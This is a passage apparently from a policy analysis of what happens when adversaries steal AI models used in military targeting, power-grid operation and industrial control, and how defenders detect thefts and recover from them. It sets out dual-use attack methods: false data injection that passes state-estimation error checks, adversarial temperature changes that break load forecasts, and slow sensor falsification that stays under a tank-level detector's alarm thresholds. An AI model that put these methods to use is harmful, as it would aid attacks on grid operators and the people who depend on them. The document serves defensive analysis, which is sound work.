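The cadets could check the advice in the easier trials because the wings and tail were visible on the screen. The commander in the river example also checks the video, and sees real bridging units exactly where the model had located them. Studying that video more carefully would not reveal the southern attack. The commander needs separate evidence, such as an intercepted order, or enough experience to wonder why the adversary is moving its bridges in daylight.

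Suppose such evidence exists in 30 per cent of cases, and a commander who has it rejects 92 per cent of steered recommendations, about as often as the cadets resisted wrong advice. Without it, the commander rejects only 20 per cent, on instinct. Overall, the commander approves 58 per cent of the steered recommendations. Better training could raise the 92 per cent slightly, but more independent reconnaissance would help far more.

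*Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) uses a mathematical model to reach a compatible result. Accurate human oversight can interrupt an attack even when the AI's predictions are unreliable, but users who accept its output too readily make the attack more successful. The model does not show how accurate a tired officer would be in a real headquarters.

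Time pressure probably makes matters worse, because looking for separate evidence takes time. The West Point experiment cannot measure this effect because its only untimed trials were practice trials without advice. The American officer in Morocco described a decision that had shrunk from two or three hours to three minutes, a much larger change than the difference between ten seconds and seven. A staff with three hours can send a second drone to look at the southern bank, but in three minutes it can do little more than look again at the video it already has.

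Rules for human control may not cover decision-support systems either. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not extend to software that recommends targets or courses of action.

In the West Point experiment, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had a judgement to compare it with. A headquarters could take a similar, simple precaution by having one officer choose where to send the reserve before seeing the model's recommendation, and looking more closely whenever the two disagree. The bridging units might deceive that officer as well, but the adversary could not have tested them on the officer beforehand, as it could on a copy of the model.

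## Models that help run power grids and other civilian infrastructure

A serious mistake in running a power grid shows within seconds, because any mismatch between supply and demand changes the frequency of the current, which North American grids keep close to 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that a drop of 0.2 Hz is a major event.

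Engineers can check whether a model's advice would break these physical limits before they act on it, but an adversary also knows the limits and therefore knows what kind of mistake to try to cause. Operators can't stop the grid while they investigate a suspect model, so something else has to take over the model's work at once.

### Shared suppliers and shared models

Large utilities can build and test their own models. Small ones tend to buy products with a built-in model, and according to Stewart and colleagues they often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to change anything. Several utilities may use the same model. For example, Dairyland Power Cooperative developed a language-model platform called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural electricity cooperatives.

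An adversary that copies a widely sold model learns something about every customer, though less about customers whose version the supplier has fine-tuned. The copy may also reveal how customers operate. CISA and its partner agencies warn that normally short-lived readings, such as voltages and flow rates, can persist in a model trained on them.

Some suppliers are putting models in devices that a thief can easily reach. The meter company Itron is adding Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano to a platform that already supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, though not all of them may get the new module. Horvath's team has read some model weights from an Orin Nano, and a meter on an outside wall is much easier to take than a crashed drone.

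### False readings that pass the error check

Grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so they use software to estimate the rest from meter readings, a process called state estimation. The "state" is a list of quantities, such as the voltage angle at each substation, that together determine how much power flows along each line. There are more meters than unknowns, so the software can also compare readings to look for faulty ones.

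In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* how an attacker could get false readings past this check. They used a simplified description of the grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the state and *e* is the meters' errors. *H* is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each part of the state on each reading. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, which measures how far the readings are from those expected under the estimate. If the residual is above a threshold, the software reports bad data.

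Suppose an attacker adds a false change *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error the attacker wants to introduce. The best estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*. The disagreement is now (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), which simplifies to *z* − *Hx̂*, the same as before, so the error check gives the same result even though the estimate has shifted by *c*.

For example, two identical power lines might supply a town. The state is a single number *x*, the power on each line in megawatts (MW). Each line has a meter that reads *x*, and a third meter at the town reads the total, 2*x*, so *H* is (1, 1, 2). The software reports bad data if the residual is above 5.

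| Situation | Three readings (MW) | Estimated *x* | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 51, 49, 100 | 50 | 1.4 | No |
| Attacker lowers the third reading by 20 | 51, 49, 80 | 43.3 | 11.6 | Yes |
| Attacker lowers the readings by 10, 10 and 20 | 41, 39, 80 | 40 | 1.4 | No |
| The same changes, with the second line out for maintenance | 91, −10, 80 | 85.5 | 12.7 | Yes |

In the third row, the operator believes the town is using 80 MW when it is really using 100. The attack fails in the last row because maintenance has changed *H* to (1, 0, 1), and a disconnected line now seems to carry power backwards.

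The attacker therefore needs an up-to-date *H* and control of enough meters. Theft can supply *H* but not control of the meters. Engineers calculate *H* from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, so it is not a learned model, and a thief would most likely find it among a utility's engineering files. Stewart and colleagues mention using models that imitate power-flow calculations to get faster answers, and an adversary who stole such a model might also be able to estimate parts of *H* from it.

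An attacker may need to falsify only a few meters. In the example the attacker has to falsify all three, but in a large grid each unknown affects only the meters near it. In a longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In most cases, ten meters were enough to introduce a chosen error into one chosen unknown. But they have to be the right ten, and many real meters are inside guarded substations.

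Liu and colleagues say that a grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. They add that their simplified equations become less accurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect. A follow-up attack they cite uses more realistic equations and requires less knowledge of the system, but aims to falsify only one power-flow measurement.

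The same algebra suggests securing some of the meters as a defence. If the operator secures the third meter in the example, the false change to that meter must be zero, so *c* must be zero too. In a larger grid, the operator can rule out the attack by securing a set of meters that determines the whole state. This takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the test grid.

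### Small temperature changes and large forecast errors

An attacker may be able to mislead a demand forecast without touching the utility's equipment, because the forecast depends on weather data that usually come from an outside service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) tested this in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They trained three types of neural network on Swiss electricity demand and city weather data from 2015 to 2017, then altered only the temperatures, by at most 4°F (2.2°C).

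The attack exploits the network's mistakes by choosing the direction of each temperature change separately, and the altered temperatures still look plausible on a graph. It raised the average forecast error from between 1.5 and 1.7 per cent to between 9 and 13 per cent. Even a change of 1°F moved one network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, when Swiss demand in the data was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. A temperature change that small surely does not alter electricity use by that much.

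Chen and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge. An attacker with only historical data trained a substitute model and used it to raise the original model's error to between 9.0 and 12.7 per cent. An attacker who lacked that data but could query the original model raised its error to between 11.7 and 13.1 per cent. For the network they examined most closely, the query attack did about as well as an attack using the model's weights. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), a companion paper, also reports that these two attacks performed similarly.

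So stealing the weights would give an attacker little advantage over being able to query the model. Chen and colleagues note that some companies, including Itron, sell forecasting as a service, which might give an adversary a way to send queries. The attacker with the substitute model had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers trained the substitute on exactly the same data as the original. But the demand figures came from a public European database, so a real adversary could get much of that data.

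A later experiment gives more reason to protect the weights. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) describes an availability attack, which withholds data instead of falsifying them. The forecasting network is made up of straight-line pieces, like the ReLU networks described earlier, so an attacker who has the weights can use an optimisation program to find the most damaging attack within a given limit on the attacker's capabilities. As a countermeasure, the paper proposes adversarial training, in which the utility trains its model on examples of the attack. The attempts to repair KataGo suggest that such training may work much better against familiar attacks than against new ones.

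### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Suppose demand tomorrow will peak at 1,000 MW, but altered temperature data lead a utility to forecast 900 MW. An error of 10 per cent is within the range that Chen's team produced. The utility schedules enough generators for 900 MW and keeps another 80 MW in reserve, so it is 20 MW short at the peak. If it can't buy or generate the rest in time, it has to disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding. A forecast of 930 MW would have caused no shortfall, because the reserve would have covered the 70 MW difference.

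Normally the utility could ask its neighbours for help. If three neighbours of the same size each have 80 MW in reserve, they have 240 MW between them, far more than the utility needs. But if all four utilities use the same forecasting model and the same weather service, one attack could mislead them all. Each would then be 20 MW short and unable to help the others.

Chen and colleagues simulated the effect on a simplified Swiss grid with seven generators and a reserve of 3 per cent of forecast demand. They lowered the forecasts with temperature changes of up to 4°F. The simulated operator had to shed load on 19 of 70 days with the substitute-model attack and 22 with the query attack. On at least 60 days, the scheduled generators could not change their output as fast as demand required.

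A real grid would probably do better than the simulated one, whose operator relied on the previous day's schedule and could not import power or start another generator at short notice. Real operators also forecast minutes and hours ahead, and would see demand rising above the forecast during the morning. To keep misleading them, the attacker would have to keep falsifying the weather data all day, and the models also use recent demand, which the attacker does not control.

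Pushing the forecasts up is safer for customers but expensive for the utility, which starts generators it doesn't need. In the simulation, the extra cost on some days was roughly $290,000 to $360,000, four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. An attacker might prefer this if it wanted to do damage for months without causing an obvious emergency.

### Testing an intrusion against a plant's own detector

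Industrial plants also use models to detect faults and intrusions. These models learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. According to CISA and its partners, some modern controllers run small models of this kind next to the machinery. An intruder with a copy of one could use it as the "operational testbed" that Schwarzer and colleagues describe.

Suppose the level in a water tank rises by 2 cm a minute while its pump is running. A model raises an alarm if the reported rise in any minute differs from 2 cm by more than 1 cm. An intruder who has taken over the level sensor reports a rise of 1.2 cm a minute. After an hour the reported level is 48 cm too low, the pump is still running, and the model has not raised an alarm.

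The plant could use a detector that also adds up the differences over an hour and raises an alarm if the total reaches 20 cm. The intruder would then have to keep the difference below a third of a centimetre a minute, so the false level would drift much more slowly. An intruder with a copy of the model could discover both rules and test a series of false readings in advance, instead of having to guess and setting off the alarm if the guess was wrong.

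The case for this danger still rests largely on analogy. Schwarzer and colleagues tested defences against copying, but did not try to evade a plant's detector. The Proofpoint and Cylance cases show that people can evade commercial detectors after copying or studying them, but an email filter does not monitor physical equipment. In a plant, sensor readings also have to be physically consistent with one another. Stewart and colleagues note that a dip in one sensor may just be a bad measurement, while a simultaneous dip in voltage and frequency across the whole system is probably real. An intruder may therefore have to falsify readings from many sensors consistently, as in the attack on state estimation.

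False alarms help an intruder. A detector that checks the readings once a minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of checks will produce more than 500 a year. An operator who has dismissed these may also dismiss a real alarm.

### Relays, operators and manual control

A mechanical float switch at the top of the tank would stop the pump in either version of the example, because it uses neither the model nor the falsified sensor. Protective relays do a similar job in a power grid by disconnecting a line or generator when the local current, voltage or frequency crosses a preset limit, regardless of the forecasting model's or state estimator's output. They can prevent a misled operator from destroying a transformer, which might take months to replace.

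However, relays protect equipment by cutting the power, and each disconnection can push more load onto the remaining lines. This happened in the accidental blackout of August 2003, which spread across parts of the United States and Canada and affected an area with about 50 million people. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Relays are therefore much better at limiting the worst physical damage from a misled model than at preventing an outage.

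Operators may notice a problem before the relays act. An engineer who remembers demand reaching 1,000 MW on the last cold Tuesday will question a forecast of 900 MW for the next one. Liu and colleagues also expect that experienced staff could spot some anomalies that the error check misses. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. These checks are most useful when the evidence comes by a separate route, which an intruder would also have to tamper with.

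If the staff stop trusting a model, they need another way to run the plant. The agencies recommend ways to return control to conventional automation or to people, and thresholds that determine when to switch. The thresholds would trigger a switch if a model suddenly produced absurd results, but the tank example shows how an attacker might stay below them. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on the model for years may lose the skills that manual control requires. A utility would have to practise running without the model while it still worked well, which would take time and probably reduce efficiency somewhat.

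The agencies also prefer designs that send data from the control network to the model without giving the model lasting access to that network. An intruder who took over a supplier's forecasting service could still send bad forecasts, but could not use the connection to reach the controls.

### How far operators let models act alone

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit a model's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guidance is voluntary, and in September 2025 Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector.

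Most reported uses of these models are still advisory, and utilities are said to be cautious about fully autonomous control of the grid. California's grid operator, for example, is piloting an assistant that helps staff handle large numbers of outage reports. Advice can still cause harm when there is little time to check it. ERCOT expects models to help its operators make faster decisions in critical moments, when a second opinion is hardest to get.

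A few systems go further. Stewart and colleagues describe one at Entergy Louisiana that has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. It is not clear how much of this the model does itself. They also say it predicts which transformers are about to fail so that the company can replace them, and conventional automation may do the rerouting.

Some models monitor fire risk near power lines in places such as California, and their warnings can trigger a system that switches off the line. An adversary with a copy of such a model might look for something harmless that it misclassifies as a fire, then use it to cut off the utility's customers. This is speculative, but it would be a civilian version of the feint at the river, and an automatic shutdown would leave no time for anyone to question the warning.

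One compromise is to let a neural network propose an action and have a conventional calculation check that it respects the grid's physical limits. This would prevent a stolen or misled model from leading the operator to overload a line, but it would not catch the false forecast. A schedule for 900 MW meets those limits and is wrong only because customers will need 1,000 MW.

CISA and its partners tell operators who buy commercial products with built-in models to negotiate contracts that disclose what AI the product contains and let the customer switch it off. They also want suppliers to warn customers about any sign that a model can give improper advice. A large utility may be able to insist on these terms, but a rural cooperative may have to accept the standard contract and might never hear that someone had copied the supplier's model.

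## What changes when a theft goes unnoticed, and how a defender recovers

The owner of a stolen model still has the original, so it may have no reason to look for a thief. The adversary can then choose when to use what it has learned. For example, a net that hides trucks from drones is worth little in peacetime, but on the first night of a war it could let an armoured column reach the border before anyone reacts.

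### Saving an exploit for the right day

Suppose the adversary has found such a net. It is an exploit, a practical way of using one of the model's weaknesses. Each use carries a 10 per cent risk that the defender will notice and correct the model. Hiding a supply convoy is worth 1 to the adversary, and hiding the opening attack is worth 100. Using the net for a convoy gains 1 but creates a 10 per cent chance of losing the 100, an average loss of 10. The adversary should therefore save the net for the opening attack.

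Waiting is also risky for the adversary, because the defender may retrain the model for ordinary reasons and spoil the exploit. If each monthly update has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the exploit has only a 26 per cent chance of still working after six months. The adversary can't check whether it still works unless it steals the new version too. An adversary that expects a war anyway therefore has a reason to start one early.

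*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) similarly argues that states see cyber capabilities as best used in surprise attacks, which tempts them to act early in a major crisis, when war may seem likely anyway. A copied model could create the same temptation, though nobody has observed this.

### The same flaw in every drone

Surprise does more damage when several systems fail at once. Suppose three drones fly over a missile launcher, and each misses it 10 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. All three will miss it only once in 1,000 flights. But if they run the same model, and a net over the launcher fools that model 90 per cent of the time, all three could miss it on nearly 90 per cent of flights. Different viewing angles would lower that figure, but adding drones of the same type would help much less than the defender expects.

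The defender could install a different model on some of the drones. Going by RAND's experiment on crafted inputs, an attack might spoil 89 per cent of the stolen model's correct answers and 75 per cent of the other model's. If the two models failed independently, the attack would fool both 67 per cent of the time. That is better than 89 per cent for the stolen model alone, but the defender has to train and test two models. The true figure would probably be higher than 67 per cent, because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others.

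### Codebreaking and radar in the Second World War

British codebreakers also had to protect a secret advantage while using it. They could read many German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and Germany could have changed its system if it had found out. Before attacking a supply ship they had located through a decoded message, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it so that the crew would blame the aircraft. An adversary with a copied model could similarly use its special nets only in bad weather, when the defender expects its drones to miss things.

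The German navy partly recovered without knowing what it had lost. In February 1942 it gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, which kept the British from reading most of the submarines' messages for about ten months. The British began reading them again with the help of captured codebooks and part of the old weakness that the upgrade had preserved, because operators sending short weather reports set the new machine to work like the old one.

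Britain and Germany both held back the same radar countermeasure during the Second World War. By 1942, British scientists knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes, but Britain did not use them until July 1943, partly for fear that Germany would copy the idea. German engineers had already discovered the technique and kept it secret for the same reason. German air defences began to change their tactics within weeks of the first raid with foil.

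Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from the electronic warfare of that period, when the advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw the device and replace it.

These parallels have limits. The British could read a German commander's orders in a decoded message, but an adversary with a copied model gets only a prediction, which may be wrong. Codebreakers could also listen without leaving anything for the enemy to find, while a net designed to fool a camera has to be in the camera's view. The net is more like the foil in that respect. But radar operators saw the foil's effect at once, whereas an operator whose model misses a truck sees the same screen as if no truck were there.

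### Known thefts, unknown thefts and false claims

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, consider what happens if one state secretly hacks another's nuclear command system. If the victim finds out, it learns that it is weaker than it thought and may decide to compromise, but if it doesn't, it may keep making threats it can no longer carry out. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model. A government that knows about the theft can have people check the model's output, replace the model, or make concessions. One that doesn't know may reject a reasonable deal because it believes its drones will find every enemy launcher.

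The thief might want to announce the theft to win those concessions. But Gartzke and Lindsay argue that if a hacking threat is detailed enough to convince the victim, the victim also learns what to repair, while a vague threat looks like a bluff. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

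Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the opponent might not be able to counter it. A thief who got a model's weights through one careless contractor may not be able to repeat the theft, and the defender can counter it by retraining the model, so both considerations favour keeping the theft secret.

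A thief could prove that it had stolen a model by publishing a few thousand of the weights, without revealing which weaknesses it had found. The defender would know about the theft but, unlike with an exposed hacking tool, would not know what to fix. An open threat might therefore work better with a stolen model than with malware, although this is speculation.

Falsely claiming to have stolen a model takes an adversary almost no effort. Suppose analysts would find 50 of 100 enemy vehicles without a model and 90 with it, but only 30 with it if the enemy were exploiting a stolen copy. A commander who believes a claim of theft with probability *p* should expect analysts to find 90 − 60*p* vehicles with the model, so withdrawing it makes sense only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 20 per cent, they should still find 78 with the model, so a commander who withdrew it in response to the claim should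 expect them to find 28 fewer.

The adversary could make the rumour more believable by arranging a few visible failures. In *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) present a mathematical model of a related tactic, again with Stuxnet in mind, in which a hidden attack leaves a state unsure how likely its own programme is to succeed. A defence ministry would have the same difficulty, since every recognition model makes mistakes and it is rarely possible to prove what caused a particular one.

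### Would stolen models make war more likely?

Much of the debate about AI and nuclear war concerns hidden missiles. If better sensors and models let one state find another's mobile launchers and submarines, it might be able to destroy them in a surprise attack. The other state, fearing this, might fire first. Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

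In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that computers cannot be relied on to remove the uncertainty that keeps such forces safe. Lin (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains the two main reasons. Some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted them, and collecting more data cannot show for certain which to ignore. The calculation also becomes harder as the data grow. For example, if each site may hold either a real launcher or a decoy, 30 sites have about a billion possible arrangements and 60 sites have about a billion billion.

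Geist also expects the hiding side to adapt, because it knows its own launchers better than the searcher does and can test countermeasures in simulations. In another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) calls Geist's "fog-of-war machines" one of the book's most inventive ideas. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes these machines as AI that makes deception more effective and so allows nuclear deterrence to hold.

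A stolen recognition model would help a country hide its missile launchers, because it could test its decoys on the searcher's own software. A government that is confident its missiles will survive has less reason to fire them early, so the theft could make a crisis safer. But that depends partly on whether the searcher knows about the theft. If it doesn't, it might trust its model and launch a strike that it would probably not have tried otherwise, miss many of the launchers, and suffer the retaliation.

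The theft of an early-warning model looks more dangerous. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that crafted inputs could corrupt leaders' understanding of a situation even if no AI system makes the final decision. People cannot review all the sensor data that inform a decision about nuclear weapons, so a false warning might reach leaders unchecked. A thief with a copy of the model could search for inputs that produce such a warning.

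Lin admires Geist's book but notes that the mathematical difficulty applies to the worst cases. Problems on real battlefields may usually be easier, and a commander may need only an approximate answer. Lonergan contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create openings for a disarming strike. She expects military AI's effect on deterrence to vary because it has so many different uses. She also notes that secrecy makes it hard for states to signal what their AI can do.

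Even discovering a theft could be dangerous. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a nuclear-armed state might mistake espionage for an attack. For example, a defender might find intruders in a network that holds both a recognition model and missile-warning software. The intruders may have come only to copy the model, but during a crisis the defender may respond before finding that out.

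All of these sources make arguments without testing them on a stolen model. The nearest experimental evidence comes from a wargame about hacking.

### What wargame players did with a secret advantage

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same fictional crisis with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. Some teams had a cyber exploit that would probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system temporarily. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The researchers randomly assigned players to these conditions. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons.

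| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a known vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A known vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, which encouraged these teams to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces. Teams that knew they were vulnerable mostly became more cautious, and some players doubted whether their own nuclear threat was still real. But several of these teams let lower-ranking commanders launch, or automated the launch, so that a hack could not prevent it. This made an accidental launch more likely.

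The results suggest that an unnoticed theft is worse for stability than a known one. The thief is in the position of the most aggressive teams, while the victim believes it isn't vulnerable and so lacks the vulnerable teams' reason for caution. This is an extrapolation, because no team in the game had a vulnerability it didn't know about.

The numbers are also small. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is about six teams. The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, and the teams did not play against a live opponent. A copied vehicle detector gives much less advantage than control over an enemy's nuclear weapons, so it would presumably inspire less confidence.

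### Detecting the problem and fixing it

Zhang and colleagues divide recovery into three stages and estimate how long each would take. These are rough planning estimates, not measurements.

| Stage | What the defender does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that the enemy is defeating the model | Highly variable |
| Decide | Develops software patches, countermeasures and new procedures | Days to weeks |
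| Act | Updates the software and trains personnel | Hours for software, weeks for personnel |

Detection depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people check the model's work. Suppose a net hides vehicles from the model in 20 pictures a day, and staff check a random 1 per cent of the pictures in which the model found nothing. They have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a hidden vehicle on any given day, and will take five or six days on average to find one. Checking 5 per cent would cut the average to less than two days, but if the drones send back 100,000 such pictures a day, staff would have to look at 5,000 of them.

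Even then, one missed truck looks like an ordinary mistake, and staff may need to find several under similar nets before they suspect an attack. Danks also points out that some sensors analyse their own data and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original picture may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. Decoys are easier to discover, at least if analysts examine every box the model draws.

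Once the staff have confirmed an attack, they must decide whether to withdraw the model at once or keep it until a replacement is ready. In the earlier example, analysts alone found 50 vehicles and the exploited model found 30, so withdrawing it would be right. If the camouflage net hid only trucks, though, the defender might keep the model for tanks and have people look for trucks.

Suppose detection takes five days, developing and testing a fix takes ten, and installing it takes half a day. At the pace of the Iran campaign, commanders would strike more than 5,000 targets in that time. More spot checks could save days by speeding up detection, while faster installation would save only hours.

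The estimate that software can be updated in hours also assumes that the defender can reach its equipment remotely. If 10,000 drones have no data link and each needs a technician for ten minutes, the update takes nearly 1,700 hours of work. A hundred technicians could do it in 17 hours if the drones were all in one place, but in a war they would be spread out.

People take longer to adjust because they have to learn new procedures and decide how far to trust the replacement. The West Point cadets described earlier were about half as likely to change their answers when told their adviser was still being tested. A model rushed into service after a theft would have a short testing record, so officers might ignore it just when it had become more reliable than the model they were used to.

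### Spare models and scrambled inputs

A defender could save time by training spare models in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the defender splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and puts one into service. If the defender learns that someone has stolen that model's weights, it replaces the model with a spare, so the thief has the weights of a model that is no longer in use.

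The weakness of this plan is that each model learns from less data. The researchers split their image data three ways and attacked the resulting models with altered images, without knowing the models' weights, architecture or training data. The models were right on only 10 to 12 per cent of the altered images, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data and attacked in the same way.

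The single model scored 8 per cent against an attacker with its weights. Spares therefore improve the score from 8 to about 11 per cent after a theft, but reduce it from 18 to about 11 per cent if there has been no theft. By this rough comparison, they are worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 70 per cent. The defender also has to notice the theft, or it will never switch to a spare. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend spares only when an attack using the model's weights is highly likely.

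The defender could instead train every spare model on all the data. Each would be stronger, but it would also resemble the stolen model more closely, so more of the thief's crafted inputs would probably work on it.

Another defence is to scramble every picture in a secret way before it reaches the model, for example by shuffling the pixels. A thief who cannot reproduce the scrambling will find it hard to calculate changes to a picture that would fool the model, even with the weights. But image models rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling destroys many of them. In the RAND test, shuffling reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. If this means percentage points, as in the team's other results, accuracy fell from 73 to 53 per cent.

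Suppose the scrambled model was 53 per cent accurate whatever the adversary did, while the ordinary model was 73 per cent accurate on untouched pictures and 8 per cent on altered ones. Scrambling would then improve overall accuracy only if the adversary altered more than 31 per cent of the pictures. An adversary hiding a few launchers would alter far fewer. The defender might still accept lower overall accuracy if those launchers mattered more than everything else in the pictures. Scrambling is also a poor choice for drones and other equipment that the adversary may capture, because the equipment has to carry the secret.

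### Whether a retrained model escapes the old exploit

RAND's experiment on attackers' knowledge also gives some idea of what replacing a stolen model can achieve. After the replacement, the thief can still use the old model as a substitute for the new one, which puts the thief in much the same position as the experiment's attackers who had no weights.

Read this way, the results suggest that simply retraining the model barely helps, raising its accuracy on the attacker's images from 8 to 10 per cent. Changing either the data or the architecture raises it to 15 or 16 per cent, and changing both to 18 per cent, so the new model still gets most of the altered images wrong. However, the attack changed every pixel, so these figures may overstate how well a printed pattern would survive an update.

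People could adapt the Go trap to other programs, which also suggests that an exact sequence of moves may stop working after an update even though the underlying weakness remains.

Defenders do much better if they have examples of the attack. Zhang and colleagues say that an exploit works only once if the defender discovers it, because training a model against a specific example is easy. That was true of their radar reflectors and of the first ring attack on KataGo. They add that an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defender can spot each new one within days. Printing another net for a truck would be much cheaper.

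If a theft goes unnoticed and the adversary saves its exploit for the opening attack, the defender cannot collect any pictures of the exploit beforehand. The defender can still search its own model for weaknesses, with at least as much access as the thief has, and train against whatever it finds. KataGo's defenders did this for nine rounds, and new attackers still found ways to win.
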